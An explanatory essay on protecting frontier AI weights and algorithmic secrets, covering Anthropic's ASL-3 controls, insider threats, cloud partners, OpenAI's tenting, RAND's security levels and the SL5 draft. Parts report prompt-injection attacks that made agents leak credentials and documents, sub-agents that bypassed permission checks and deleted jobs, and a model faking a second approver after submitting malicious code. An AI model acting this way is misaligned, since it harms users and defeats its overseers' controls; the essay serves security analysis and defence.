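### The ten controls

| Control | What it does |
|---|---|
| Outbound data limits | Slow down large transfers out of sensitive systems |
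| Second-person approval | Makes a second employee approve requests for access to weights |
| Approved software only | Keeps other programs from running on employees' devices |
| Hardware security keys | Tie logins to a physical key, which a fake login page cannot copy |
| Approved devices only | Let only company-managed devices log in to systems that contain weights |
| Storage restrictions | Keep weights from being saved to cloud storage outside the company's control |
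| Hourly re-authentication | Makes the holders of powerful cloud accounts prove who they are every hour |
| Network segmentation | Makes it harder for an intruder to move from a less sensitive system to a more sensitive one |
| Central monitoring | Collects logs in one place and flags unusual patterns |
| Approved networks only | Reject sensitive operations from anywhere else, even with valid credentials |

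The outbound limits rely on the size of the file, which Anthropic describes as several terabytes. A slow transfer gives the security team more time to notice it. But the company does not publish the limits, so outsiders cannot work out how long a theft would take.

Hourly re-authentication defends against stolen sessions. When an administrator logs in, the system gives her computer a token, and anyone who steals it can act as her until it expires. If it expires after an hour, a thief who steals it at a random moment has half an hour on average. Even in a full hour, a thief with a one-gigabit connection could copy less than a third of a file the size of Kimi K3, provided the system also cuts off transfers when the session ends. Re-authentication confirms the administrator's identity but doesn't establish whether her task still requires access, so it can't replace an expiry date on the access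 list.

Second-person approval is the control closest to a read-in, because someone has to agree before a colleague gets access. Anthropic says only that the approver is a second employee. RAND proposes that several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy. An approver who shares the requester's team and deadline has the same reason to say yes as program managers who approve access to their own SAPs.

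Several of the other controls mainly stop outsiders who pretend to be employees. An engineer already has an approved laptop, a hardware key and access to the approved network, and she can re-authenticate whenever required. If she wanted to steal the weights, the main obstacles would be the limits on outbound data, the storage restrictions, the monitoring and, if she did not already have access, the need for a second person's approval. Monitoring is less reliable against someone whose job involves moving large files, as the NSA found with Snowden.

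None of the ten controls covers background checks, the length of the access list or the removal of people who have changed jobs. Anthropic may well address all of these without listing them. The February report does mention clearances for Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work that runs on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Its users must have at least a Secret clearance and work on an accredited network, even though they only send the model questions.

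Some details are deliberately withheld. Anthropic removed a footnote on second-person approval in February, citing public safety, and again in April, citing intellectual property. According to the security blog, the August report omits caveats on six of the ten controls and does not identify which six. This is reasonable, since a list of exceptions would help a thief, but readers therefore know what the controls are without knowing how often they apply.

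### Sophisticated insiders

Anthropic excludes three kinds of attacker from the scope of ASL-3: any state program that specifically targets the company, including by recruiting an insider; about ten non-state organizations with resources like a state's; and what Anthropic calls "sophisticated insiders".

In its February report, Anthropic defines a "sophisticated insider" by access rather than technical skill, as someone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access to them. Elsewhere in the report, the company mentions only persistent access. Under the wider definition, which the April report repeats, Anthropic does not promise that ASL-3 will stop an engineer who has no access now but could request it.

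Nearly everyone on the invented roster for a frontier model would be a sophisticated insider, including Hughes, who copies the file to a new data center; Nair, who studies the model's internals; and Marsh, who administers the machines. A salesperson who cannot request access is an unsophisticated insider, and ASL-3 does include protection against her. The standard therefore covers threats from employees outside the compartment, but not from the people admitted to it. It would not have covered Snowden either, although nothing he did required advanced skills.

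This is a large gap because compartments exist mainly to limit what admitted people can do. Under SCI and SAP rules, security officers keep checking people after the read-in, on the assumption that some will prove disloyal or careless. A company that relies only on keeping other people out has no barriers inside its perimeter.

Anthropic has some protection against these insiders even though they are out of scope. Second-person approval, for example, makes it harder for an engineer to get access on false pretenses. But the definition covers people with persistent access, who presumably do not need a new approval each time they use it. After the Snowden leaks, the House Intelligence Committee recommended requiring a second person for every transfer to removable media. The equivalent for weights would be a second approval for each copy, which Anthropic's description of the control does not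 mention.

The company says this is because defending against sophisticated insiders and the most capable states would take more security investment than it has made so far. In August it added that no other frontier AI developer met that standard either. Admitting this is more useful than claiming a protection that does not exist, because governments and customers can then decide which risks to accept.

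Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives three reasons. The company keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies. AI improves attackers' abilities faster than defenders can improve their systems. And as Anthropic blocks other ways of obtaining its models' abilities, such as distillation, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

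Anthropic's weights have become more valuable. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the company was using an unreleased model heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) wrote that the theft of this model would be extremely bad and objected that Anthropic still applied only ASL-3 precautions. Keeping a model internal prevents outside customers from querying or distilling it, but does little to reduce the risk from employees who can reach the machines it runs on.

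Anthropic has started to study what stricter protection would involve. In May 2026, it set a deadline of September 30 for the first phase of a set of long-range security projects. On October 19, it reported that it had built a prototype of its key workflows and infrastructure under "extreme security practices" and had broadly met the first goal. A prototype can show which jobs would become slow or impossible before the company imposes the rules on everyone, but it does not protect any weights until the company adopts it.

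### Do cloud partners' employees count as insiders?

Anthropic's February report lists Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure among the services that offer its main models. A model has to be in a machine's memory to answer questions, so Claude's weights are in other companies' data centers. Google also develops Gemini, which competes with Claude.

Anthropic's safety policy promised protection against corporate espionage. In a 2025 online discussion, a critic argued that a senior executive at a cloud company could probably order employees to obtain weights stored on its machines, and that if ASL-3 could not stop this, Anthropic was not keeping its promise.

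Anthropic's security chief replied that the company applied ASL-3 in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions for any partner. The critic understood the company's position to be that people at the partners who could reach the weights were sophisticated insiders, whom the standard had never covered.

The critic found this confusing because the policy then in force described insiders as "internal employees", and few readers would have guessed that the term included executives at a rival. The critic thought this left hundreds of people, many of them outside Anthropic, with the motive and opportunity to get the weights. It also seemed to follow that an executive at a partner company could download Claude's weights to a personal computer without Anthropic counting it as a failure of its standard.

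The critic has the stronger case on the wording, because "corporate espionage" naturally includes spying by a competitor that rents out servers. Anthropic's position is easier to defend on the facts. Whoever owns a machine has physical access to it and usually controls much of its software, which limits what a tenant can do to keep the owner out, even if the owner is called an outsider.

Large cloud providers restrict what their own staff can reach, and a cloud partner that stole a customer's files would break its contract and might lose many other customers. Those consequences would deter a company more than they would deter an individual technician whom a foreign intelligence service has recruited.

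At the 0.1% yearly rate assumed earlier, a list of 300 people with access, including those at partners, would have a 26% chance of including at least one thief in a given year and a 3.7% chance of including at least two. If Anthropic counted only its own 50 people with access, it would estimate those chances at 4.9% and 0.12%. Both list lengths are illustrative, but leaving out the partners would make the risk look several times smaller than it was.

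In the classified system, the Department of Defense admits contractors' employees by name, after a government official has agreed that each one needs access. An AI company could address this dispute the same way, by requiring its cloud partners to name every person who can reach the machines that hold its weights and adding those names to its own roster. The partners might resist, because their technicians serve many customers and change shifts often. The roster would also be long, but the company would learn from it how many of its partners' employees can reach those machines.

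Anthropic lets a much larger group of outsiders query its models. They work for vendors that supply human feedback for training. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* puts their number at roughly 50,000 and says that only the vendors had vetted them. Between May 2025 and April 2026, their conversations ran without the filters that block dangerous biology questions, because the traffic was labeled for internal use. The label gave most of these workers more freedom than they needed, and it also turned off the record of what the filters would have caught. A later review of stored conversations found no evidence of worrying misuse.

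*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* also describes a smaller incident. In April 2026, people working for data-labeling vendors used a security hole in one platform to get a key to several models. They had access to one of them, Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors could query the model but never had access to its weights, so they couldn't keep running it after the key stopped working.

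### OpenAI's tents

OpenAI's best-known restriction controls who may know about a project. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that under a practice called "information tenting", the company's staff could learn about sensitive algorithms and new products only after joining the project's "tent". While OpenAI was developing its o1 reasoning model, employees had to check that a colleague was also in the tent before discussing it in shared parts of the office. Intelligence analysts have to make the same check before discussing intercepted messages with a colleague.

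A person close to the company told the newspaper that at first people tended to get access to either everything or nothing. Over time, OpenAI began to read people in only to what they needed.

Tenting protects algorithmic insights and product plans. It does little to protect the weights, because an administrator outside the tent might be able to copy the whole file while knowing only its code name.

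Secrecy about a method may also not last long. In January 2025, about four months after OpenAI first offered o1 to the public, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable reasoning model without needing o1's weights. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using distillation, which tenting cannot prevent.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI also kept some of its technology on computers isolated from other networks, used fingerprint scans to control entry to some rooms, and had increased security at its data centers. OpenAI also denied internet connections by default. An ordinary office network lets a computer contact any address except those on a blocklist, so a thief can send files to any address that nobody has blocked. Under default denial, a computer can contact only addresses that someone has approved.

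OpenAI had described part of this system in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, published in June 2024. Its research network allowed outgoing traffic only to predefined destinations. Access to storage that held sensitive weights required approval from more than one person, and the company could make permissions expire after a set time. As described, this is closer to the invented roster than Anthropic's list is, because the permissions can expire. But the description is more than two years old, and it does not specify how often OpenAI used temporary permissions for weights.

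Default denial also has a weakness, because attackers can send stolen data to an approved destination. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, describes Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that runs inside a restricted environment on the customer's computer. The environment had to allow connections to Anthropic's servers for the product to work. An outside researcher found that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent upload the customer's documents to an attacker's account on those servers. The upload passed the network check because the servers were on the approved list.

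Anthropic fixed the problem by also checking which account each request belonged to. It concluded that approving an address means approving everything a computer can do at that address. A weights server that may contact only one storage service is still unsafe if a thief can open an account with that service. The approval has to specify the account and purpose as well as the address, much as a SAP billet belongs to a particular job in a particular organization.

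Neither Anthropic's list of controls nor OpenAI's 2024 description includes the number of people who can copy the weights, so outsiders cannot compare either company's access lists with RAND's caps. Publishing a total for each kind of access would give a thief little help, since it would not name anyone. It would also make it harder for a company to let its access lists grow unnoticed.

By August 2026, both companies also had to worry about what their own models might do on a network. Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out critical abilities in cyberattacks. thezvi linked failures at OpenAI to a recent hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. The models were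 taking a security test without their usual safeguards, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment had given them internet access.

### Agents that work under an employee's account

In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have rejected outright giving Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. By May 2026, such access had become routine and had made the company's developers more productive. Anthropic's April report on Mythos Preview says the model sometimes gets fairly sensitive internal access, which increases the risk of exposing sensitive data.

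An agent often gets this access from the person who starts it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs on the user's own computer and can use that person's files, command line and network connection. If an engineer may delete jobs on a cluster of machines, an agent running under her account may be able to delete them too. The company decided that the engineer needed this permission, perhaps years ago and for another purpose, but nobody has decided that the agent needs it.

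Bell and LaPadula already worried about malicious programs that run with an honest user's permissions. An agent can cause the same problem without being malicious, by misunderstanding its task or following instructions from someone else. In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic tested the second possibility by tricking a colleague into giving Claude Code harmful instructions disguised as routine work. The instructions included sending the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address, which Claude did in 24 of 25 attempts.

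Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would have worked, either keeping the credentials out of its reach or blocking the outgoing message. Training the model to be suspicious would not have been reliable, because the instructions came from the user the agent was supposed to obey. Anthropic observes that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing.

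The August report describes a more serious case, in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster that held very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging this employee's use of AI or covering it with automated monitoring. Because of outdated instructions, the main agent started sub-agents with their permission checks turned off. Anthropic found out about the sub-agents when one of them deleted a large number of jobs.

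Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but cannot confirm this because it has no record of what the agent was doing. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the permission checks. However, thezvi quotes Anthropic's admission that monitoring still did not cover all employees, or all activity on clusters with very sensitive resources.

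It is unclear from the published accounts whether the cluster held model weights, and nothing suggests that any agent tried to copy them. The incident matters for weights because a person who was allowed to use the cluster passed that access to an agent, which passed it on to other agents with fewer restrictions. In a compartment, someone with access cannot grant it to a colleague, let alone allow that colleague to grant it to more people under looser rules.

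The mistake was probably not isolated. In its April report, Anthropic had mentioned two cases in which Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs. The company loses time and money when a job is deleted, but it can usually run the job again, whereas it could not undo a mistake that sent weights outside the company.

### Need-to-know for an agent

The executive order on classified information ties need-to-know to a specific government function. For an agent, the natural equivalent is the task it has been given. Let U be the set of things an employee may do and T the set of things her task requires. An agent that inherits her permissions gets all of U. Under need-to-know, it would get only

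U ∩ T,

where ∩ means the things that are in both sets. If the agent hands part of the task to a sub-agent, and that part requires T′, the sub-agent gets U ∩ T ∩ T′. Each step can remove permissions but never add any, so no sub-agent can do more than the agent that started it. In the incident on the cluster, the permissions grew instead.

Nair, from the invented roster, may run code beside the weights and delete jobs on a research cluster. She asks an agent to delete the failed jobs from yesterday's experiment. The agent needs to see the list of jobs and delete those with that experiment's label, but not to run code beside the weights or delete anyone else's jobs. If it gets the label wrong and tries to delete a colleague's job, the cluster blocks the deletion.

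Anthropic already applies part of this idea in Claude Cowork. The user's credentials stay outside the environment where the agent runs its code, and that environment gets a separate token with narrower permissions for one session. The company can cancel the token without locking out the user. Anthropic is still considering whether agents in general should have their own identities or act as extensions of the user, and expects the answer may be a mixture of both.

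Giving an agent its own account makes its access to weights easier to trace and revoke. If Nair's agent uses her account, the log records only that Nair opened a file. If the agent has its own account, with Nair listed as the owner, the security team can tell her actions from the agent's and can shut off the agent while she keeps working. A company should still hold Nair responsible for the tasks she gives it. Otherwise, employees could use agents for things they would not want to do under their own names.

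Deciding what belongs in T is the hard part. Clearing failed jobs is well defined, but "find out why the model performs worse this week" might require access to anything. The shipping analyst had the same problem when she could not say in advance which report would mention her missing vessel. An agent can request more access as it works, but somebody has to answer those requests, and an agent may make them far more often than a person would.

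Anthropic found that the more approval requests Claude Code users saw, the less attention they paid to each. Users approved about 93% of requests, but many of these were presumably harmless, so the figure does not show how many bad ones got through. After Anthropic gave the agent a restricted area in which it could work without asking, the number of requests fell by 84%. A company could do the same on a research cluster by letting an agent read and calculate freely inside a fixed boundary, and requiring a person's approval only when the agent wants to delete other people's work, change permissions or send anything out.

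Two-person control over weights should similarly require approval from two identified people, and the system has to confirm that neither approval came from an agent working under a person's account. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 in July 2026 and deliberately gave it internet access, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project. It then used a second account it controlled to make it look as if someone else had approved the change.

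Using a second agent as the approver would be weaker than it looks. The calculation for access lists assumed that people become thieves independently, but copies of a model have the same weights. Instructions that mislead one copy will probably mislead most of the others, as the 24 successes in 25 attempts suggest. A different model might catch some of these errors, but developers often train models on similar data, so the two could share weaknesses.

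Clearance does not transfer well to AI agents either. They have no debts or foreign contacts for an investigator to ask about, and the threat of prison, which deters some people from stealing, does not apply to them. However, a company can put a model through the same situation thousands of times before trusting it, which no employer can do with a job applicant. The results are useful only if the model behaves the same way at work as it does in tests.

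Reading an agent out of a compartment takes more than canceling its token. Agents increasingly keep notes, settings and files that they reload the next time they start, and Anthropic warns that harmful instructions hidden there could survive from one session to the next. This saved material could also carry a password or a research secret into an unrelated task. Somebody has to delete or review it when the task ends.

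Most agents could do their work without access to the weight files, since writing code or analyzing results requires at most querying a model. Keeping agents away from the files would also protect against a model that tried to copy itself. In its April report, Anthropic listed the security of its weights among its defenses against this, but rated the combined effect of those defenses as weak. It relied more on its judgment that Mythos Preview was unlikely to try.

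## RAND's compartment scheme for AI research secrets

OpenAI's tents control who may know about an algorithm, which was the original purpose of government compartments. RAND's 2024 report on weights did not cover such secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends that report to algorithmic insights, such as a new architecture, a way of cleaning training data or a trick for running a finished model on fewer chips.

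RAND describes what a company would have to do if it wanted to keep an insight from a certain kind of attacker, but doesn't try to decide which insights a company should protect.

### Five levels of attacker

Both reports use the same five security levels and define each one by the attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
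| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal hacking groups, corporate spies and insiders | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state intelligence services | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

RAND calls the levels SL1 to SL5, and each includes the measures of the levels below it. Insiders do not fit the figures for SL3, since a disgruntled researcher has far less money and expertise than a criminal group but already has access. RAND put insiders and criminal groups in the same level because defending against either takes about the same investment.

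By RAND's definitions, a level 4 system can "likely" stop most operations of its kind, while a level 5 system can only "plausibly" be claimed to do so. In 2024, RAND considered level 5 impossible for weights at the time and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* is more optimistic about running finished models, and concludes that proven technology is enough to build highly secure data centers for that purpose, with limited connectivity and fixed software. Researchers who rewrite their code every day would find it hard to work in such a data center.

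### Why insights need compartments more than weights do

A company can keep every copy of its weights on a few servers, and RAND bans them from laptops as early as level 2, but insights are harder to confine. A training recipe may exist as code, as an internal document and in the memories of the people who developed it. Parts of it may turn up in chat messages, abandoned experiments and drafts of conference papers. A thief can hack into systems to copy the code, steal the document or persuade a researcher to describe the recipe.

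Insights also take up far less data than model weights. At RAND's example output limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, copying Kimi K3 would take centuries, but a ten-page description of a training recipe, roughly 30 kilobytes of text, would take four and a half minutes. Workshop participants told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the core of today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. The researchers saw no strong relationship between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

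They list 44 methods of attack, 38 of them from the weights report. The six new ones are:

- learning secrets from former employees
- drawing them out of current employees in conversation
- watching or listening from outside the building
- hiding recording devices inside it
- reading screens over people's shoulders
- tampering with training data so that a model later leaks secrets

Reading screens is easier than it may seem. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies, testers saw sensitive information in 91% of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. A thief who spent 15 minutes looking at a weights file on a screen would get nothing useful from it.

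Stolen weights give the thief a working model immediately, while a stolen insight can improve every model the thief builds afterward, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. For example, someone who stole the method of training models on human feedback before it was published could have made any language model they trained much more useful.

Since a company cannot gather its insights in one guarded place, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend limiting how many insights any one person or computer holds. To see the benefit, suppose a company has eight important insights and 400 researchers, each with a 0.1% chance per year of becoming a thief, as assumed earlier. If every researcher can see all eight insights, the chance of losing them all in a year is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or 33%, and the expected number stolen is 8 × 0.33, or about 2.6.

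If the company divides the researchers into eight compartments of 50, with one insight in each, the chance that it employs at least one thief is still 33%, because compartments don't change how likely each person is to steal. But each insight now has only a 4.9% chance of being stolen, and the expected number of stolen insights falls to about 0.4. If ten executives and administrators can still see all eight insights, the chance of losing everything in a year goes back up to 1%.

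### From informal sharing to separate buildings

Level 1 has no compartments. At level 2, managers share sensitive research only with the teams that need it, and anyone who wants to share it more widely has to justify it. The practice depends on managers' discipline and costs little.

At level 3 the company makes the compartments official. It gives each one a codeword that reveals nothing about its contents and an access list of named people, who must sign a nondisclosure agreement specific to that compartment. Software enforces the list, records what passes between compartments and raises an alarm about unusual patterns. These steps resemble a government read-in, but level 3 requires only an ordinary background check. Researchers can no longer use their own laptops or phones for this work.

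At level 4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an intruder who takes over one compartment's servers cannot decrypt another's files. The operating system tags every file derived from a secret one and blocks copies to unapproved places. Each recipient's copy contains a unique marker. The company also plants slightly altered versions of its secrets, such as a recipe with one setting changed, and watches for them to appear elsewhere. The altered recipes may be more useful than the markers, because a researcher who describes a recipe from memory will not reproduce the marker but may repeat the false setting.

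At Level 4, employees also need approval for foreign travel, have to report relationships that could expose them to pressure, and may have their bags searched when they leave. They can work remotely only from a few approved locations.

At level 5, the most sensitive compartments have separate staff, buildings and suppliers. Nobody works in two of them at once, and a transfer requires a formal review and sometimes a waiting period. The buildings meet the government's standards for SCIFs. Researchers need a government clearance or an equivalent, cannot work remotely, and might have to live on the site. Los Alamos also isolated its scientists, but the leading ones could talk freely across groups within the site. Level 5 would separate the groups from each other as well. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that such separation is particularly hard for AI research, because researchers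 often need to combine insights from several areas.

### ALPINE and SUMMIT

The paper illustrates the levels with one request at an invented company. The company's training team has found a recipe that reaches a given level of performance with much less computing power than competitors need. Dr. Chen, who works on the data team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of training data so that her team can decide what data to prioritize next. From level 3 on, the training team's compartment has the codeword ALPINE and the data team's has the codeword SUMMIT.

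| Level | What Dr. Chen receives | How she gets it |
|---|---|---|
| No compartments or basic security | The full recipe | A colleague pastes it into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop |
| 1 | The full recipe | She opens it in the training team's files, which any employee can reach |
| 2 | A summary of how efficiency varies with the data | Her manager asks the head of the training team, who shares the summary |
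| 3 | A summary without the recipe's techniques or settings | ALPINE's owner approves the request, an ALPINE researcher writes the summary, and it goes through a monitored channel that raises an alert for a first transfer |
| 4 | The same kind of summary, with a marker identifying her copy | Two ALPINE staff approve it, and a special transfer system re-encrypts it with SUMMIT's keys under the control of several people |
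| 5 | The same kind of summary | An office with no access to technical content forwards her request, two ALPINE researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people oversee its delivery on a storage device |

The biggest change in what Dr. Chen learns comes at level 2, where she gets a summary instead of the recipe. At higher levels she receives roughly the same information through a longer process. Those levels mainly make it harder for a thief to get the recipe some other way. Two people handle her request at level 2, and at least four do at level 5, or six if the people who oversee the delivery have no other role.

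Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not estimate how long any of this takes. Suppose an answer takes one day at level 2 and a week at level 5. If Dr. Chen needs only one answer, she can probably wait. But research questions often lead to others, and if she needs four answers, one after another, she waits four days at level 2 and four weeks at level 5.

The summary may also leave out what Dr. Chen most needs to know. Suppose the recipe works badly when the training data contain many duplicates. The ALPINE researchers might regard this as a detail of their own settings and omit it, and her team might then choose a large dataset full of duplicates. An ALPINE researcher would probably have mentioned the problem in a short conversation, but at level 5 she does not know who works in ALPINE. The Army officers at Oak Ridge made a similar mistake about what the plant's staff needed to know.

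Too many good summaries create the opposite problem, because Dr. Chen may be able to work out part of the recipe if she learns how efficiency changes with one kind of data after another. Monitoring at level 3 should flag anyone who makes many requests, but conscientious researchers do that too. It is therefore a slight overstatement to say, as the example does, that an intruder who controls all of SUMMIT's computers at level 4 learns nothing about ALPINE, since the intruder would at least find the summaries.

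### Twenty experts, one of them in AI research

The scheme rests mostly on expert judgment. RAND held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 with 20 participants, of whom ten attended in person and ten contributed remotely in their own time. Four had expertise in security engineering, four in security leadership, three in recruiting or manipulating people for intelligence, and three in hardware security. Only one had expertise in AI research, and only one in AI safety. The team also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each, read published cases, and asked for comments from participants and from attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

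Experts judged whether each type of attacker could carry out each attack and whether defenses could stop it. The team turned the experts' yes-or-no answers into five-point scores, looked for gaps between attack and defense, and adjusted the levels to reflect them. The report points to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix describes the compartments and contains no scores. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the experts were nearly unanimous about an attack or evenly split.

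This evidence is reasonably good on how attackers steal secrets, because the participants knew the subject and many of the attacks have real precedents. The experts considered human intelligence, which includes recruiting employees and getting them to talk, the most serious threat. Three of them specialized in that field, which may have influenced the ranking. Still, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues can point to cases such as a 2025 US indictment accusing an engineer of uploading a technology company's secrets and leaving to start his own firm.

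There is much less evidence on how much compartments would slow researchers down. The participants had little experience of AI research between them, and nobody tested the scheme at a company or measured its effect on the pace of work. The 2024 study had a better mix of participants for this question. RAND interviewed 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies, six of them outside security, and four independent AI experts who had worked at such organizations.

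The 2026 experts agreed that insights need sophisticated compartments and that levels 1 and 2 are ordinary good practice. They disagreed about physical security at the higher levels. Some experts from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing, shielded rooms and protection against stray electronic signals were necessary or worth the money. Those from intelligence agencies mostly considered these measures essential for defending against states.

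The intelligence specialists may know of classified cases that they cannot describe, which would be a good reason to believe them, though they may also be used to budgets that no company has. A company can avoid part of the dispute by starting with cheap measures, such as moving whiteboards away from windows, and postponing shielded rooms until it has evidence that a state is trying to listen in. But a specially built facility can take years to finish, so a company that waits will get its protection late.

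Experts generally agreed that strong security was necessary and that it would reduce productivity, but they disagreed about whether the protection justified the loss in a particular company. Participants in the RAND study of weights had a similar disagreement about output limits. Some considered the limits extremely useful and easy to tolerate, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and seriously hinder legitimate work.

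To settle this, the experts would need to know how much compartments slow research, as a rough calculation shows. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. The gain from a secret recipe that halves a company's computing needs therefore equals about eight months of typical progress. If compartments slow the company's own research by 20%, it loses eight months of progress in 40 months. If they slow it by 5%, it takes more than 13 years to lose that much.

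At the higher figure, a company could lose as much progress in a little over three years as one theft would give a rival. Strict compartments would make commercial sense only if thefts were otherwise likely to be frequent or unusually damaging. At the lower figure, they would be worthwhile if they prevented even one such theft a decade. The workshop did not estimate the slowdown, but a company could do so by trying level 3 rules on a few teams and comparing their output with that of similar teams.

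A government might reach a different answer from the same figures. For example, an insight that makes it easier to build a biological weapon could be worth protecting even if protection would cost the company more than a theft. Either way, a short-lived insight is a poor candidate for level 5, because competitors might discover it independently before the building is ready.

### AI assistants that have read everything

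Access lists for people do not help much if everyone uses an AI assistant that can read every compartment. A coding assistant bases its suggestions on its training data or on files it can look up. If it has access to all of a company's code, it might answer Dr. Chen's question about data by reproducing part of the ALPINE recipe. She would not have broken any rule, and might not realize that the suggestion came from a secret file.

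Outsiders can exploit the same access. In 2025 researchers showed that planted instructions could make GitHub Copilot Chat, a widely used coding assistant, leak code and passwords from private projects.

Intelligence agencies face this problem too. Fortune (2026) reported criticism of Pentagon discussions about training language models on secret data, and warned that the right prompt could extract any confidential file used in training. That probably overstates the danger, because models do not memorize all their training data. But nobody can reliably predict which passages a model will reproduce, so an agency would have to treat all of them as exposed.

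Under Bell and LaPadula's label rule, a model's label has to include the compartments of everything in its training data, because training on a document is a way of copying from it. A model trained on ALPINE and SUMMIT files gets the label {ALPINE, SUMMIT}, and Dr. Chen, who has only {SUMMIT}, may not use it. A model trained on every compartment would be available only to people with access to all of them, and at level 5 no one would have that access.

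A more practical solution is to keep secret files out of the assistant's training and let it look them up with the permissions of whoever is asking. Dr. Chen's assistant could then search SUMMIT but not ALPINE. The company can change those permissions quickly, whereas removing a secret from a trained model is difficult and may require retraining it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues address only part of this problem. At level 2 they restrict training on sensitive insights for models that outsiders can use, and at level 4 they ban coding assistants that send data to outside vendors. An AI company that runs its own assistant could comply with the ban and still let that assistant read every compartment. The workshop also took place in May 2025, before Anthropic routinely gave Claude such broad internal access, so the experts were judging a smaller problem than companies had a year later.

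### What weights reveal about research

Weights and insights have separate sets of levels, but someone with access to the weights can learn some of the insights. Anyone who can inspect a weights file can infer much of the architecture from the number and size of its tables, but much less about how the company chose its data or ran the training. Even without the file, researchers have used ordinary paid access to reconstruct one table of weights, the embedding matrix, from OpenAI models.

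Nair, the researcher on the invented roster who runs code beside the weights, will learn about the architecture even if she isn't on the access list for its compartment, so the company should add her. At level 5, where people may belong to only one of the most sensitive compartments, the company would then have to keep her out of the others, even if her work on deception required knowing how the model was trained.

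It also limits how a company can combine the levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow a company to protect its weights more strictly than its insights, such as weights at level 4 and insights at level 2. They do not allow the reverse, because each insight level includes the measures for weights at the same level. Otherwise, a thief who could not get into the architecture team's compartment could steal the model and work out the architecture from it.

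## The SL5 draft standard for guarding weights

RAND's five security levels define which attackers a company should be able to stop, but they don't specify what to build. The SL5 Standard for AI Security is a draft specification for reaching SL5, the highest level. Version 0.1 appeared in March 2026, and it applies the rules for sensitive compartmented information to model weights more directly than any other proposal.

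The SL5 Task Force, a project within a US nonprofit, wrote the draft. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner lead the group, and its roughly 50 participants include decision-makers at AI labs, national security leaders, chip suppliers and security engineers. Being named as a contributor does not imply endorsement, so a lab engineer's name on the draft does not indicate that the lab will adopt the rules.

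The task force wants AI companies to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 therefore focuses on preparations that take years, such as constructing buildings, ordering chips and setting up a vetting system, so that companies have the option by 2028 or 2029. The group plans to cover the rest in later versions. Thiergart's team is also prototyping mock SL5 data centers in coordination with frontier AI companies, according to MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers.

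### The weight enclave

A weight enclave is a set of machines that holds the protected weights and every system that needs direct access to them to train the model, run it or study its internals. A larger isolated network, with no connection to the internet, surrounds the enclave. Employees use this network to write code and run less dangerous models. A guarded link lets code and questions into the enclave and lets answers out.

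Computers in the enclave run only programs that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. The signature lets a machine detect any later change to the program. The draft also bans interactive coding (typing a command, looking at the result and typing another) in the enclave.

System administrators would lose much of their power at SL5. Normally, whoever controls a server can read the data its chips are processing. At SL5, each accelerator would keep its own encryption keys and block the server from reading its memory. Even an administrator with full rights on the server could not override this. Snowden's privileges would have gained him much less on such a machine. But chip designers have to include these features before manufacturing starts, and the task force does not know whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

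The enclave and the larger network must both be in what the draft calls Red Zones, which follow the construction rules for SCIFs, including soundproofing and radio shielding. Nobody may bring in a wireless device, camera or microphone. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) describes an alleged attempt to make a recording at OpenAI, the kind of leak this ban addresses.

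The draft's cabling rule is stricter than the government's. A SCIF needs specially protected cables only for unencrypted traffic, but the draft requires them even for encrypted traffic from a weight enclave.

Each enclave must fit in a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Staff move weights between enclaves on encrypted drives. These rules would make a finished model easier to guard, but they could prevent a company from training one model across several data centers. The task force lists that as an open problem.

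### How fast the weights could leak

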